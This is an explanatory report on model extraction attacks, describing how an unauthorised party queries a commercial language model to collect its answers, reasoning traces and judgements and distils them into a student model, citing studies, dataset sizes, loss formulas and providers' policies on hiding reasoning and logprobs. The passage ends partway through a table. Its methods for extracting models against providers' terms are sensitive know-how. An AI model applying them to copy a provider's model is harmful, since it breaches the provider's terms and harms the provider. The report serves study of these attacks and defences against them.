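# Three tiers of model extraction: collecting a model's answers, its reasoning and its judgements

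## What can be taken from a model that can only be queried

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model's abilities by querying it, without access to its weights. The weights are the numbers adjusted during training, billions of them in a large language model, and anyone with the file that contains them has the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access by the query, so customers see only the models' outputs. Those outputs are enough to train another model. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, whether or not anyone has allowed it. The model that supplies the outputs is the target model (papers also say teacher or victim), and the model trained on them is the student model. An attacker is anyone who collects a target model's outputs for training without the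 provider's permission.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) formalize the procedure in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. The attacker chooses prompts x₁ to x_N within a query budget, records the target's responses M(x₁) to M(x_N), and then searches for the student M′ that minimizes the total loss, Σ L(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ)), where L measures how far the student's output is from the target's. The attacker doesn't need access to the target's internals, but what can be extracted depends heavily on what M(x) contains, which the provider decides.

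### What a provider returns and what it keeps

Developers usually reach a commercial model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send a prompt and receive a response. The response always contains text, which the model produces as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the system then draws one. The customer receives the drawn tokens, while the provider keeps the weights and most of the probabilities.

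Current models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. Providers now show less of this trace than they used to. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models that followed return a summary. Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw trace. A different model writes the summary, which recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 return only on request. The customer also receives the complete trace, encrypted so that their software can send it back with the next message but cannot read it. OpenAI's guide for developers describes much the same policy, under which developers cannot see the raw reasoning but can request a summary. Google describes its summaries for Gemini as "synthesized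 versions of the model's raw thoughts".

The hidden reasoning can be far longer than the visible text. OpenAI says it can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and both OpenAI and Anthropic charge for all of it at the output-token rate. An attacker therefore pays for the full trace but receives only the answer and perhaps a summary.

OpenAI chooses to withhold the reasoning trace for some models but not others. Its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers how to treat the unedited trace of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and adds that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer the unedited trace for now.

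### From solving for the weights to training on text

Early research on extraction aimed to recover much smaller models exactly. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked models on Amazon's and BigML's machine-learning services, which they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. These services returned a confidence value with each prediction, and for simple models those values can be used to calculate the parameters. A logistic regression on d input features has d + 1 unknown parameters, a weight vector w and an offset β. Its confidence for input x is p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), which can be rearranged as ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β. This is a linear equation in the unknowns, so d + 1 random queries are generally enough to solve for the whole model. On Amazon's service, the attack took 650 queries and 70 seconds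 to produce a copy of a digit classifier that agreed with the original on every input tested. Extracting a decision tree from BigML required a different method and 4,013 queries.

The team then tested a countermeasure, returning only the predicted labels. Extraction still worked, with agreement above 99%, but it took up to 100 times as many queries.

A year earlier, researchers at Google had studied those extra numbers while working on an unrelated problem, how to compress large models into small ones that need less computation to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, credit the idea of compression to Rich Caruana and his collaborators. They observed that a small model can learn something about how a large classifier generalises from the probabilities the classifier gives to wrong answers. For example, a classifier is very unlikely to mistake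 an image of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. They called the full set of probabilities "soft targets".

Raw probabilities are awkward to learn from, because the interesting ones are so small. The remedy is a temperature T in the function that turns the network's raw scores zᵢ (its logits) into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary output. Suppose a handwritten 2 gets a probability close to 1 of being a 2, one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. The last two barely affect training. At T = 20, the value the team used for handwritten digits, the relative weights become 1, 0.50 and 0.35, and the student can learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. A small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 errors on the test set. When it was also trained to match the large network's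 soft targets, it made 74 errors, compared with 67 for the large network. In another run, the team removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected its bias against the digit, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Its only information about 3s came from the probabilities the large network gave them on images of other digits.

This kind of matching needs the whole distribution. A digit classifier produces only ten probabilities, but GPT-4 produces about 100,000 at every position in the text. When Carlini, Paleka and colleagues wrote *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they knew of no production API that returned them all. OpenAI's API returns probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens per position, according to its developer reference page *Create chat completion*. Those 20 will often hold most of the probability, so it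 is hard to tell how much is lost by leaving out the rest. Hinton and colleagues said that much of the useful information was in the ratios of very small probabilities, but they also found that a student much too small for its task did better when training largely ignored the least likely outputs.

Even the top 20 logprobs (logarithms of the token probabilities) seem to be disappearing from the strongest models. The evidence is fairly direct but comes mostly from developers' forums. One thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces an OpenAI error message: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Google was still promoting logprobs in July 2025, when *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them for the chosen token and its top alternatives. Since then, a developer posting as J_Kvt has reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro,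 3.6 Flash)* that the newer models don't return logprobs, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

Attempts to recover a model's weights have not produced a whole language model either. Carlini and colleagues extracted only the final layer of commercial models, and OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. Zhao and colleagues consider complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. Carlini and colleagues distinguish fidelity, where the copy must give the same output as the original on every input, from accuracy, where it only has to do as well on some kind of task. Accuracy is enough for an attacker who wants a useful language model.

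Plain text serves that purpose well. Let p be the target's probabilities for the next token and q the student's. Matching the full distribution means minimising −Σᵥ p(v) log q(v) over every token v in the vocabulary, while training on text means minimising −log q(y) for the one token y that the target produced. Because y is drawn from p, the average of the second quantity over many draws equals the first. (The equality is exact only if the provider samples from p without altering it.) With enough responses, the student moves towards the same distribution it would have reached from the full probabilities, but it needs more examples because each one is noisier. Tramèr and colleagues faced the same tradeoff when they gave up the confidence values.

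Zhao and colleagues cite an early demonstration on language models, in which Krishna's team made working copies of services built on BERT, a Google model from 2018, using only query access. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told US senators that "distillation" now commonly means prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. She distinguishes this from the 2015 method of the same name, which its inventors designed for image and speech recognition (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

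### Where the collected output enters training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, including much of the public internet, and acquires most of its general knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which comes next, it learns to reproduce example responses token by token. Developers can use text from a target model in either stage without special tools, because the training software processes it like any other text.

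In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that scored higher. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. For some tasks, a short program can score the rollouts by comparing a number with the known solution or running tests on code. Where no such program exists, developers use a grader, a model that scores or compares responses, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. RL requires a great many rollouts, so a developer may collect a grader's scores for a while and then train a reward model to predict them, instead of querying the grader every time.

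SFT on a target's text is off-policy training, because the student learns from text that another model wrote. RL on the student's own rollouts is on-policy, and it has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. Researchers measure how likely a student is to succeed at least once with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct; pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A student that solves a problem once in a hundred independent tries has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@64 of about 47%, which gives RL some successes to reinforce. If the student never succeeds, the usual remedy is a cold start, an initial round of fine-tuning that teaches the model to solve some of the tasks.

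Distillation can speed up or replace parts of this process, but not all of it. Toner concludes that nobody can steal an entire model this way, because the attacker still needs a student model worth training and the computing power to train it.

### Answers, reasoning and judgements

An attacker can collect three tiers of output from the target model. The first is answers, the final responses to prompts, which the student model learns to imitate. The second is reasoning, meaning as much as the attacker can get of the trace that led to each answer. The student learns to imitate this too, so its training examples include the intermediate steps. The third is judgements. The student writes its own attempts, the target scores or compares them, and the student learns from those judgements through reinforcement learning, without needing to train on any text the target wrote.

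The tiers are numbered for analysis, and attackers need not follow them in order. An attacker with a capable student model might begin with judgements, and another might collect all three kinds of output at once. The numbers also do not rank the tiers by difficulty. Providers hide reasoning traces, but a model returns a judgement as ordinary visible text because a request for a score is just another question.

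The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, instead classifies model extraction by use. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists four uses: generating synthetic data, extracting chains of thought, cleaning data and modelling rewards. The first three serve pre-training and SFT, and the last serves RL.

| Tier | What the attacker collects | Where it mainly enters training | Nearest use in the CNAS list |
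|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Final responses | Pre-training, SFT | Synthetic data generation |
| Reasoning | Traces, or parts and summaries of them | SFT, sometimes pre-training | Chain-of-thought extraction |
| Judgements | Scores, comparisons, critiques | RL, directly or through a reward model | Reward modelling |

The table has no separate row for data cleaning, in which the target model picks out duplicates or faulty solutions in a dataset the attacker already has. The target delivers a judgement, but that judgement only decides which text the student will imitate. The reasoning and judgement tiers also overlap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, includes a method called autograding, in which the attacker wants the target to explain how it assessed a response as well as give a score. That explanation is itself reasoning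 and can serve as training text.

### Permitted and unauthorised distillation

Distillation is also routine engineering. Toner notes that Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics commonly distil commercial models in their research, which the industry largely accepts as long as they are not building a competitor. Other examples from CNAS include Black Forest Labs, which made smaller versions of its own image generator, and the Allen Institute for AI, which used distillation in developing its open model Olmo 3. OpenAI sells distillation as a service, and its API can store responses for use in its distillation product.

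Attackers use the same distillation technique as authorised developers, but without permission and often with less access. The Frontier Model Forum points out that authorised distillation may draw on a teacher's internal probabilities or hidden states, so a company shrinking its own model can still use the soft targets of 2015, while outsiders work from its outputs.

The rules that bind an outsider are primarily contractual. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a notice to developers, cites the company's Usage Policy and Terms of Service as prohibiting illicit distillation. Toner also describes the campaigns that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported in 2026 as breaches of contract, because their purpose was to train competing models.

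CNAS defines "adversarial distillation" more narrowly, as unauthorised extraction at scale to develop models for a foreign adversary or for entities under its jurisdiction or direction. An American start-up that broke the same terms of service to build a rival model would not meet this definition, though it would still be an attacker in the sense of collecting outputs without permission. An attacker's queries may look no different from benign ones. The Frontier Model Forum says people also use every method on its list for benign purposes.

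## First tier: training on the target model's answers

Training on answers takes four steps: choosing prompts, collecting the target's responses, filtering them, and fine-tuning the student on those that remain. Attackers don't publish their methods, but academic and non-profit groups do much the same work openly and report which choices helped. Two of the most detailed accounts come from OpenThoughts, a collaboration that builds public training datasets, and the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data behind every stage of its Olmo 3 models.

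### From prompts to a fine-tuned student

The choice of prompts makes a large difference to the student's performance. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) compared 27 sources of programming questions, including forum posts by people and questions from language models. For each source, they assembled 31,600 questions, had the same target model answer them, and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter student on the answers. The student trained on the best source had an average score 17 points higher than the one trained on the worst. Human-written questions had no consistent advantage over synthetic ones. Adding sources for variety didn't help, and a mix of the best two beat a mix of sixteen by about 5 points.

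Because a model samples its tokens, it can answer the same prompt in many different ways. Guha and colleagues collected sixteen responses per question, so the 1.2 million examples in their final dataset come from only about 75,000 questions. These responses include reasoning traces as well as answers, but answers alone would be handled the same way.

Filtering removes responses that would teach the student something unwanted. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) discarded incomplete or very repetitive responses, code that failed its tests, and text that mentioned other AI developers. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without a separate reasoning trace, they also removed any traces from the examples and replaced responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ones from GPT-4.1.

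The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x and a response made up of the tokens y₁ … y_T, the per-token losses add up to

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If a response is three tokens long and the student gives those tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its probability for the whole response is the product, 0.1, and the loss is −ln 0.1 = ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The individual tokens contribute 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the second token, the least likely, accounts for more than half of the loss. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the loss falls to about 1.31. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026), for instance, computed the loss only on the answers.

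This is sequence-level distillation, which Kim and Rush introduced for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). Ideally, the student would match the target's probabilities over all possible responses, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁵ possible responses of just three tokens. Kim and Rush therefore used beam search to get one high-probability translation of each training sentence from the large model, and trained the small model on those translations as if people had written them. *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, by Lambert, shows that this replaces the target's whole distribution with a single response, which leaves exactly the loss above. The method also works between models that divide text into tokens differently, because the student's software can re-tokenise plain text, whereas matching probabilities token by token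 generally requires a shared vocabulary.

The loss depends only on how likely the student was to write what the target wrote, not on whether the response is true or how the target arrived at it. For example, if a prompt asks for the product of two six-digit numbers and the response gives only the result, a student can lower its loss by learning that such answers have eleven or twelve digits and that the last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors. But the middle digits require multiplication, and the response doesn't show how to do it. Format and tone, by contrast, are fully visible in every response.

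### The imitation study of 2023

In early 2023, many developers were fine-tuning open models on text from ChatGPT, and some reported that their models nearly matched it. The makers of Vicuna, one of these models, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by building their own imitation models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, using datasets that ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

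Most of this data came from ChatGPT responses that users had already posted online, so the researchers didn't need to query the model for it. The broad dataset combined about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 responses from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. A second, narrow dataset targeted Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions. The researchers gave ChatGPT a few example questions with answers and had it write 6,000 more like them.

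The broad models looked very good at first. About 70 crowd workers, who weren't told which model had written each response, rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. More data brought the style closer to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT used a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before fine-tuning, 50% after 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million. A second response from ChatGPT itself used one 83% of the time. The share of responses that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%.

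Ability did not follow. On tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the broad models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse, however much data the team added. Moving to a larger base model helped much more. The scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31, show the contrast between broad and narrow imitation:

| Fine-tuning data | 7B student | 13B student |
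|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

Training on only 6,000 narrow examples closed 7 of the 11 points between the 13B model and ChatGPT. Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format rather than from new knowledge, because the test counts only exact matches and the narrow examples all had answers a few words long, while the broad data taught the student to write paragraphs. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop after broad training to a tension between conversational data and the benchmarks.

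They explained the overall result by arguing that a model acquires its knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on a dataset a thousand times smaller mostly teaches it how to present that knowledge. On this view, imitating a better-informed model can do harm, because a student trained to state facts it doesn't know learns to guess. They concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and far more varied dataset, or a better base model.

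### What has changed since

Developers now have both. Lambert gives approximate sizes for three datasets that were standard in their time: Stanford Alpaca, an early set of chat responses; Tülu 3, a general set from the Allen Institute; and OpenThoughts3, built by Guha and colleagues. The other figures come from Ettinger and colleagues and the later OpenThoughts-Agent project.

| Dataset | Year | Examples | Tokens | Content of the responses |
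|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Alpaca | 2023 | 52,000 | about 10 million | Answers |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | about 1 million | about 500 million | Answers |
| OpenThoughts3 | 2025 | 1.2 million | about 10 billion | Traces and answers |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2025 | 2.15 million | not stated | Answers |
| Olmo 3 Think | 2025 | 2.27 million | not stated | Traces and answers |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | 2026 | 100,000 | not stated | Records of agents at work |

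From Alpaca to OpenThoughts3, the number of examples grew 23-fold and the number of tokens a thousandfold. The average example went from about 190 tokens to more than 8,000, largely because of the reasoning traces. Nathan Lambert, a core contributor to Olmo 3, puts that project's SFT data at 20 billion tokens in his Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Epoch AI, a research organisation that CNAS cites, estimates 6.4 billion for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* reports training on 45 billion, 300 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used.

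Many of these datasets are free to download. For example, NVIDIA released a collection of SFT and RL data alongside *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). An attacker therefore gains little by collecting answers to ordinary questions, and has more reason to collect answers that demonstrate skills the open datasets lack.

Agentic work, in which a model operates a computer over many steps, has been one of those skills. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 100,000 records of GLM-4.7, another open model, carrying out tasks. Qwen3-32B's average score on seven agentic benchmarks rose from 22.8% to 44.8% without any reinforcement learning. With only 10,000 records, the much smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 2.7% to 15.9% on three benchmarks. Gudibande and colleagues did not see this kind of gain in ability from broad imitation, but their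 training data was different. A record of agentic work contains each command the target ran and its output, so the student is trained on much of the procedure as well as the outcome. Because GLM-4.7 is an open model, the records may also include some of its reasoning.

Lambert expects imitation to be most useful for this kind of entry into a new domain. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A developer who is behind could collect a frontier model's responses to some physics prompts and use them for a first round of SFT. He adds that the student would still need a lot of work to come near the best open models.

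Training on answers alone still seems to transfer format better than computation. After SFT on its 2.15 million examples, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct scored 87.7 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and 8.2 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The finished model scored 88.8 and 57.9. Imitation brought instruction-following almost to its final level, while most of the gain in competition mathematics came from later training. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the later stages used different data and methods, but the pattern is similar to the one from 2023.

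### Writing tasks and cleaning data

An attacker can also use a target's ordinary output without training the student to imitate it. For example, the target can write tasks for later reinforcement learning (RL). Each task needs a problem statement, an environment, and a way to check whether an attempt succeeded. For software, a common method is to take a real code repository, introduce a fault that makes some of its tests fail, and describe the problem in plain language. A language model can supply both the fault and the description. One task can be used for many rollouts, whereas a response is one fixed example. Lambert says finding prompts is now often the hardest part of building a dataset, especially prompts that come with a carefully designed RL environment.

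The quality of the tasks matters too. Raoof and colleagues ran the same RL procedure eight times on the same 8-billion-parameter model, changing only the source of the tasks. The model averaged 15.1% before training. The best source raised this to 21.7%, while the worst left it at 14.1%, a drop within the normal variation between runs. The best tasks were short programming-contest problems that the team had rewritten as single Python functions, with synthetic descriptions and automatically generated tests.

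A model can also simulate the environment. Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 write entire sessions of tool use, including the user's requests, the assistant's messages and the results the tools would have returned. They produced 200,000 sessions covering 42,600 functions, which would have been very hard to collect from working software, and used them for SFT.

The other use is cleaning data that the attacker already has. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as work of this sort, in which a developer uses many of a model's tokens to refine existing data into a small amount of good training text. Guha and colleagues tested one version, in which a model helps choose the training questions. For code, they had GPT-4o-mini rate the difficulty of each question and kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, they had a GPT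 model answer each question and kept the questions with the longest answers. Compared with choosing at random, the best filter raised average scores by 4% for mathematics and 6% for code. Raoof and colleagues kept the agentic tasks to which GPT-5 gave the longest responses and gained about 3 points. In both projects a different model wrote the text that the student imitated, so the length filter used only the length of GPT's answers.

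Checking the answers was much less useful. Guha and colleagues generated twice as many answers as they needed, applied various filters and trained on the remaining half. For mathematics, filtering by GPT verification gave an average score of 40.0, compared with 41.6 for a random half. No filter in any subject clearly beat keeping everything, so they dropped the filtering step. A wrong final answer may do little damage when the response also includes pages of mostly sound reasoning. The result might well be different for answers without traces, where the student trains only on the answer.

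### Why the strongest model is often not the best source

Researchers have repeatedly found that an attacker who queries the strongest model available can end up with a worse student. For ordinary answers, the main evidence is *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, in which Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five base models on responses from twenty others. Larger and stronger models did not reliably produce better students. Xu and colleagues argue that the usual ways of choosing a source model fail because they don't account for its compatibility with the student.

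OpenThoughts twice found that a stronger model can be a worse teacher. In 2025, Guha and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba. R1 was stronger on several benchmarks, by 23 points on one set of science questions, yet training on QwQ's responses produced better students in both code (44.2 against 42.3) and mathematics (44.2 against 41.6). A year later, Raoof and colleagues collected records of five models performing agentic tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the best of the five at the tasks but by far the worst source of training data. Students trained on its records averaged 11.9%, compared with 18.2% for those trained on records from the older GLM-4.7. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but one possible reason is that OpenAI hides its models' reasoning, so the records from GPT-5.3-Codex may have included less explanation of its actions.

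In Olmo 3, by contrast, the student had already learned most of what imitation could teach it. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on traces from Qwen3-32B made their 7-billion-parameter model worse. They then paired each of those responses with one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, and trained the student to prefer the better of the two. This raised its average score from 70.1 to 72.7, so the student could still learn from Qwen3-32B's responses after imitating them had stopped helping.

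The loss may partly explain why compatibility matters. A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the loss, about twenty times as much as a token at 0.8. Training therefore concentrates on tokens to which the student gives a low probability, which may be crucial steps or just unfamiliar phrasing. A target that writes very differently from the student will produce a lot of unfamiliar phrasing. The best source can also change during training. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on small models from the French company Mistral, found that the weaker of two in-house models was the better source in pre-training, while the small models benefited from a stronger one in post-training.

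Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, dispute how much this matters in practice. They repeated earlier mathematics experiments that had favoured weaker sources and found that most of the students scored lower after distillation than before it, so those experiments had mostly compared how much each source harmed the students. They then picked 15 reasoning tasks on which the students were far behind and had much to gain. Most students improved, and where two sources differed widely in ability, the stronger one gave equal or better results.

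The advantage came mainly from quantity, because a stronger model answers more questions correctly and more of its responses survive filtering. Guha and colleagues and Raoof and colleagues removed that advantage by giving every source the same number of examples, which makes the findings easier to reconcile. However, all three studies used reasoning traces or agentic records, and only Xu and colleagues tested ordinary answers.

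An attacker therefore can't choose a target from a leaderboard and has to train trial students to find out which model's responses work. Sometimes that model will be an open one, which anyone can run without breaking a provider's terms. Lambert takes this as evidence that developers of open models depend less on Claude and GPT than their critics assume. His argument is strongest for mathematics and everyday programming, where good open models already exist, and weaker for a skill that only one company's model has.

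## Second tier: training on the target model's reasoning

An answer gives the student the result of the target's work, and a reasoning trace gives it the work as well. The training procedure hardly changes. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), for example, each training example consists of a question, the trace enclosed between two markers, and the final answer, and the loss counts every token after the question. For a trace r₁ … r_K and an answer y₁ … y_T, that loss is

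L = −Σₖ log p(rₖ | x, r₁ … rₖ₋₁) − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, r₁ … r_K, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The second sum is the answer-only loss, except that the student now predicts the answer from the trace as well as the question. The first sum is new and usually much larger, because a trace can run to thousands of tokens.

### One multiplication, two training texts

Suppose the question is 47 × 36. The two kinds of training text might look like this:

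| Answer only | Trace and answer |
|---|---|
| 1,692 | 36 is 30 + 6. 47 × 30 = 1,410. 47 × 6 = 272. Together that makes 1,682. Check 47 × 6 again: 40 × 6 = 240 and 7 × 6 = 42, so it is 282, not 272. Then 1,410 + 282 = 1,692. The answer is 1,692. |

With the text on the left, the student has to get from the question to four digits without writing anything down. In the text on the right, each number follows from a few nearby numbers; for example, 282 is the sum of 240 and 42. The final answer only repeats the previous sentence, so nearly all of the loss comes from the steps. Lowering this loss makes the student more likely to split a product into parts, recheck a partial result and replace a wrong one. On a new problem, the trained student writes its own trace and can use each intermediate result in later steps.

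The loss treats all tokens alike, so training makes both the wrong number, 272, and its correction slightly more likely. A worked solution without the error would avoid this, but it would contain no example of noticing a mistake, which the student needs because it will make mistakes of its own.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, makes a similar point in its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Solutions written by people often leave out reflection and verification, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn either. DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero learned both through RL that rewarded only correct final answers and the right format. Its traces grew longer during training, and it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often. A trace from such a model therefore records habits that took a large RL run to produce.

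### How much the trace adds

The most direct evidence comes from training the same student with and without traces. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) did this with two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on questions with conflicting evidence, some of which the model should decline to answer. Adding traces raised the F1 score for refusals, which penalizes both missed and unnecessary refusals, by about 14 points for each model. Answer quality rose by 12 and 17 points. The runs with traces also used 3–6% more source examples, which seems too few to explain the gains.

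*The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on outputs from the commercial models GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the student scored 0.8% before training, 3.4% after training on questions and answers, and 52–55% after training on reasoning traces. On the MATH benchmark, which has harder problems, it scored 11.3% with answers alone and 12.1–16.3% with traces, a much smaller difference. The low starting score on GSM8K suggests that the untrained model often failed to give an answer in the expected form, so part of the gain there may come from learning to write out a solution at all.

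The reasoning trace matters less for agents, whose training records already show much of the procedure, but it still helps. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), removing the reasoning from the training records lowered a student's success rate on website tasks from 41.5% to 33.6%.

### From 800,000 traces to 1,000

The two best-known experiments with traces date from January 2025. In the larger one, DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train six smaller open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen series and two from Meta's Llama series. To collect the reasoning examples, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each prompt from a version of R1 that had finished its first round of RL. It kept only the correct responses and dropped any whose traces mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This produced about 600,000 examples,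 and DeepSeek added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions and other general tasks.

The full set has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. That is close to the 4 billion in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) and well below the 6.4 billion estimate that CNAS cites. The students received SFT on this data and no RL. The table gives pass@1 in per cent on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition; MATH-500, 500 easier competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions.

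| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't write a separate trace, scored 9.3, 74.6 and 49.9 on the same tests. The 7B student was far ahead of it in competition mathematics and about level in science. DeepSeek also tried to match distillation by running more than 10,000 steps of RL on a 32B Qwen model. It scored 47.0 on AIME and 55.0 on GPQA, well below the student of the same size that had only imitated R1.

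The smaller experiment, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples. The researchers collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and obtained a reasoning trace and an answer for each from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, whose API returned the model's reasoning at the time. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then selected the 1,000 from across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long traces. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 on AIME 2024, from 84.0 to 92.6 on MATH-500 and from 49.0 to 56.6 on GPQA Diamond.

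The student had also learned to use extra reasoning time. When it tried to stop, the researchers could suppress the marker that ends the trace and append the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry"; after the added word, it reread the question and found the third. With this method, the model scored 56.7 on AIME, but the gain was only two problems, so the score is weaker evidence than the example.

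Selection mattered a great deal. Training on a random 1,000 examples gave an AIME score of 36.7. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3, and the difference between that and the score from the selected 1,000 was well within the margin of error. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of reasoning in pre-training and that fine-tuning merely activated the ability. Gudibande and colleagues explained their 2023 results in much the same way, but their broadly trained models' scores hardly changed, whereas here the AIME score nearly doubled. Both results are possible if the base model already has the necessary skills but can learn to apply them one after another only from reasoning traces.

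Later results make 1,000 examples look like a good start rather than a substitute for a large dataset. A 32B Qwen model scored 46.7 on AIME 2024 after training on 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces and 63.3 after 17,000, according to Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*. The public datasets from the OpenThoughts project tell a similar story for 7B students:

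| Examples | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| 114,000 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| 1 million | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| 1.2 million | 53.3 | 53.7 |

Quantity alone can't explain the last step, since Guha and colleagues also changed the questions and the source model. Within five months of R1's release, their open project's final 7B student averaged 55.3 across twelve benchmarks, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's own 7B student.

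Repeated sampling stops helping sooner for agentic work. When Raoof and colleagues enlarged a dataset by collecting more attempts at the same tasks, their student model stopped improving between 31,600 and 100,000 records. Its scores kept rising when they rewrote the task descriptions to make the requests more varied.

Developers who own both the teacher and the student have since added other methods. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how the makers of DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra let the student write its own rollouts while one or more teacher models give feedback on every token. That feedback comes from the teacher's token probabilities. Providers mostly withhold these, so an attacker who receives only text is largely limited to the fine-tuning used in 2025.

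### Four kinds of reasoning material

Because the leading providers no longer return raw traces, "reasoning data" can refer to texts that differ in who wrote them and what source material the writer had.

| Material | Who writes it | What the writer works from |
|---|---|---|
| True trace | The target, before it answers | The question |
| Provider's summary | Usually another model that the provider runs | The true trace |
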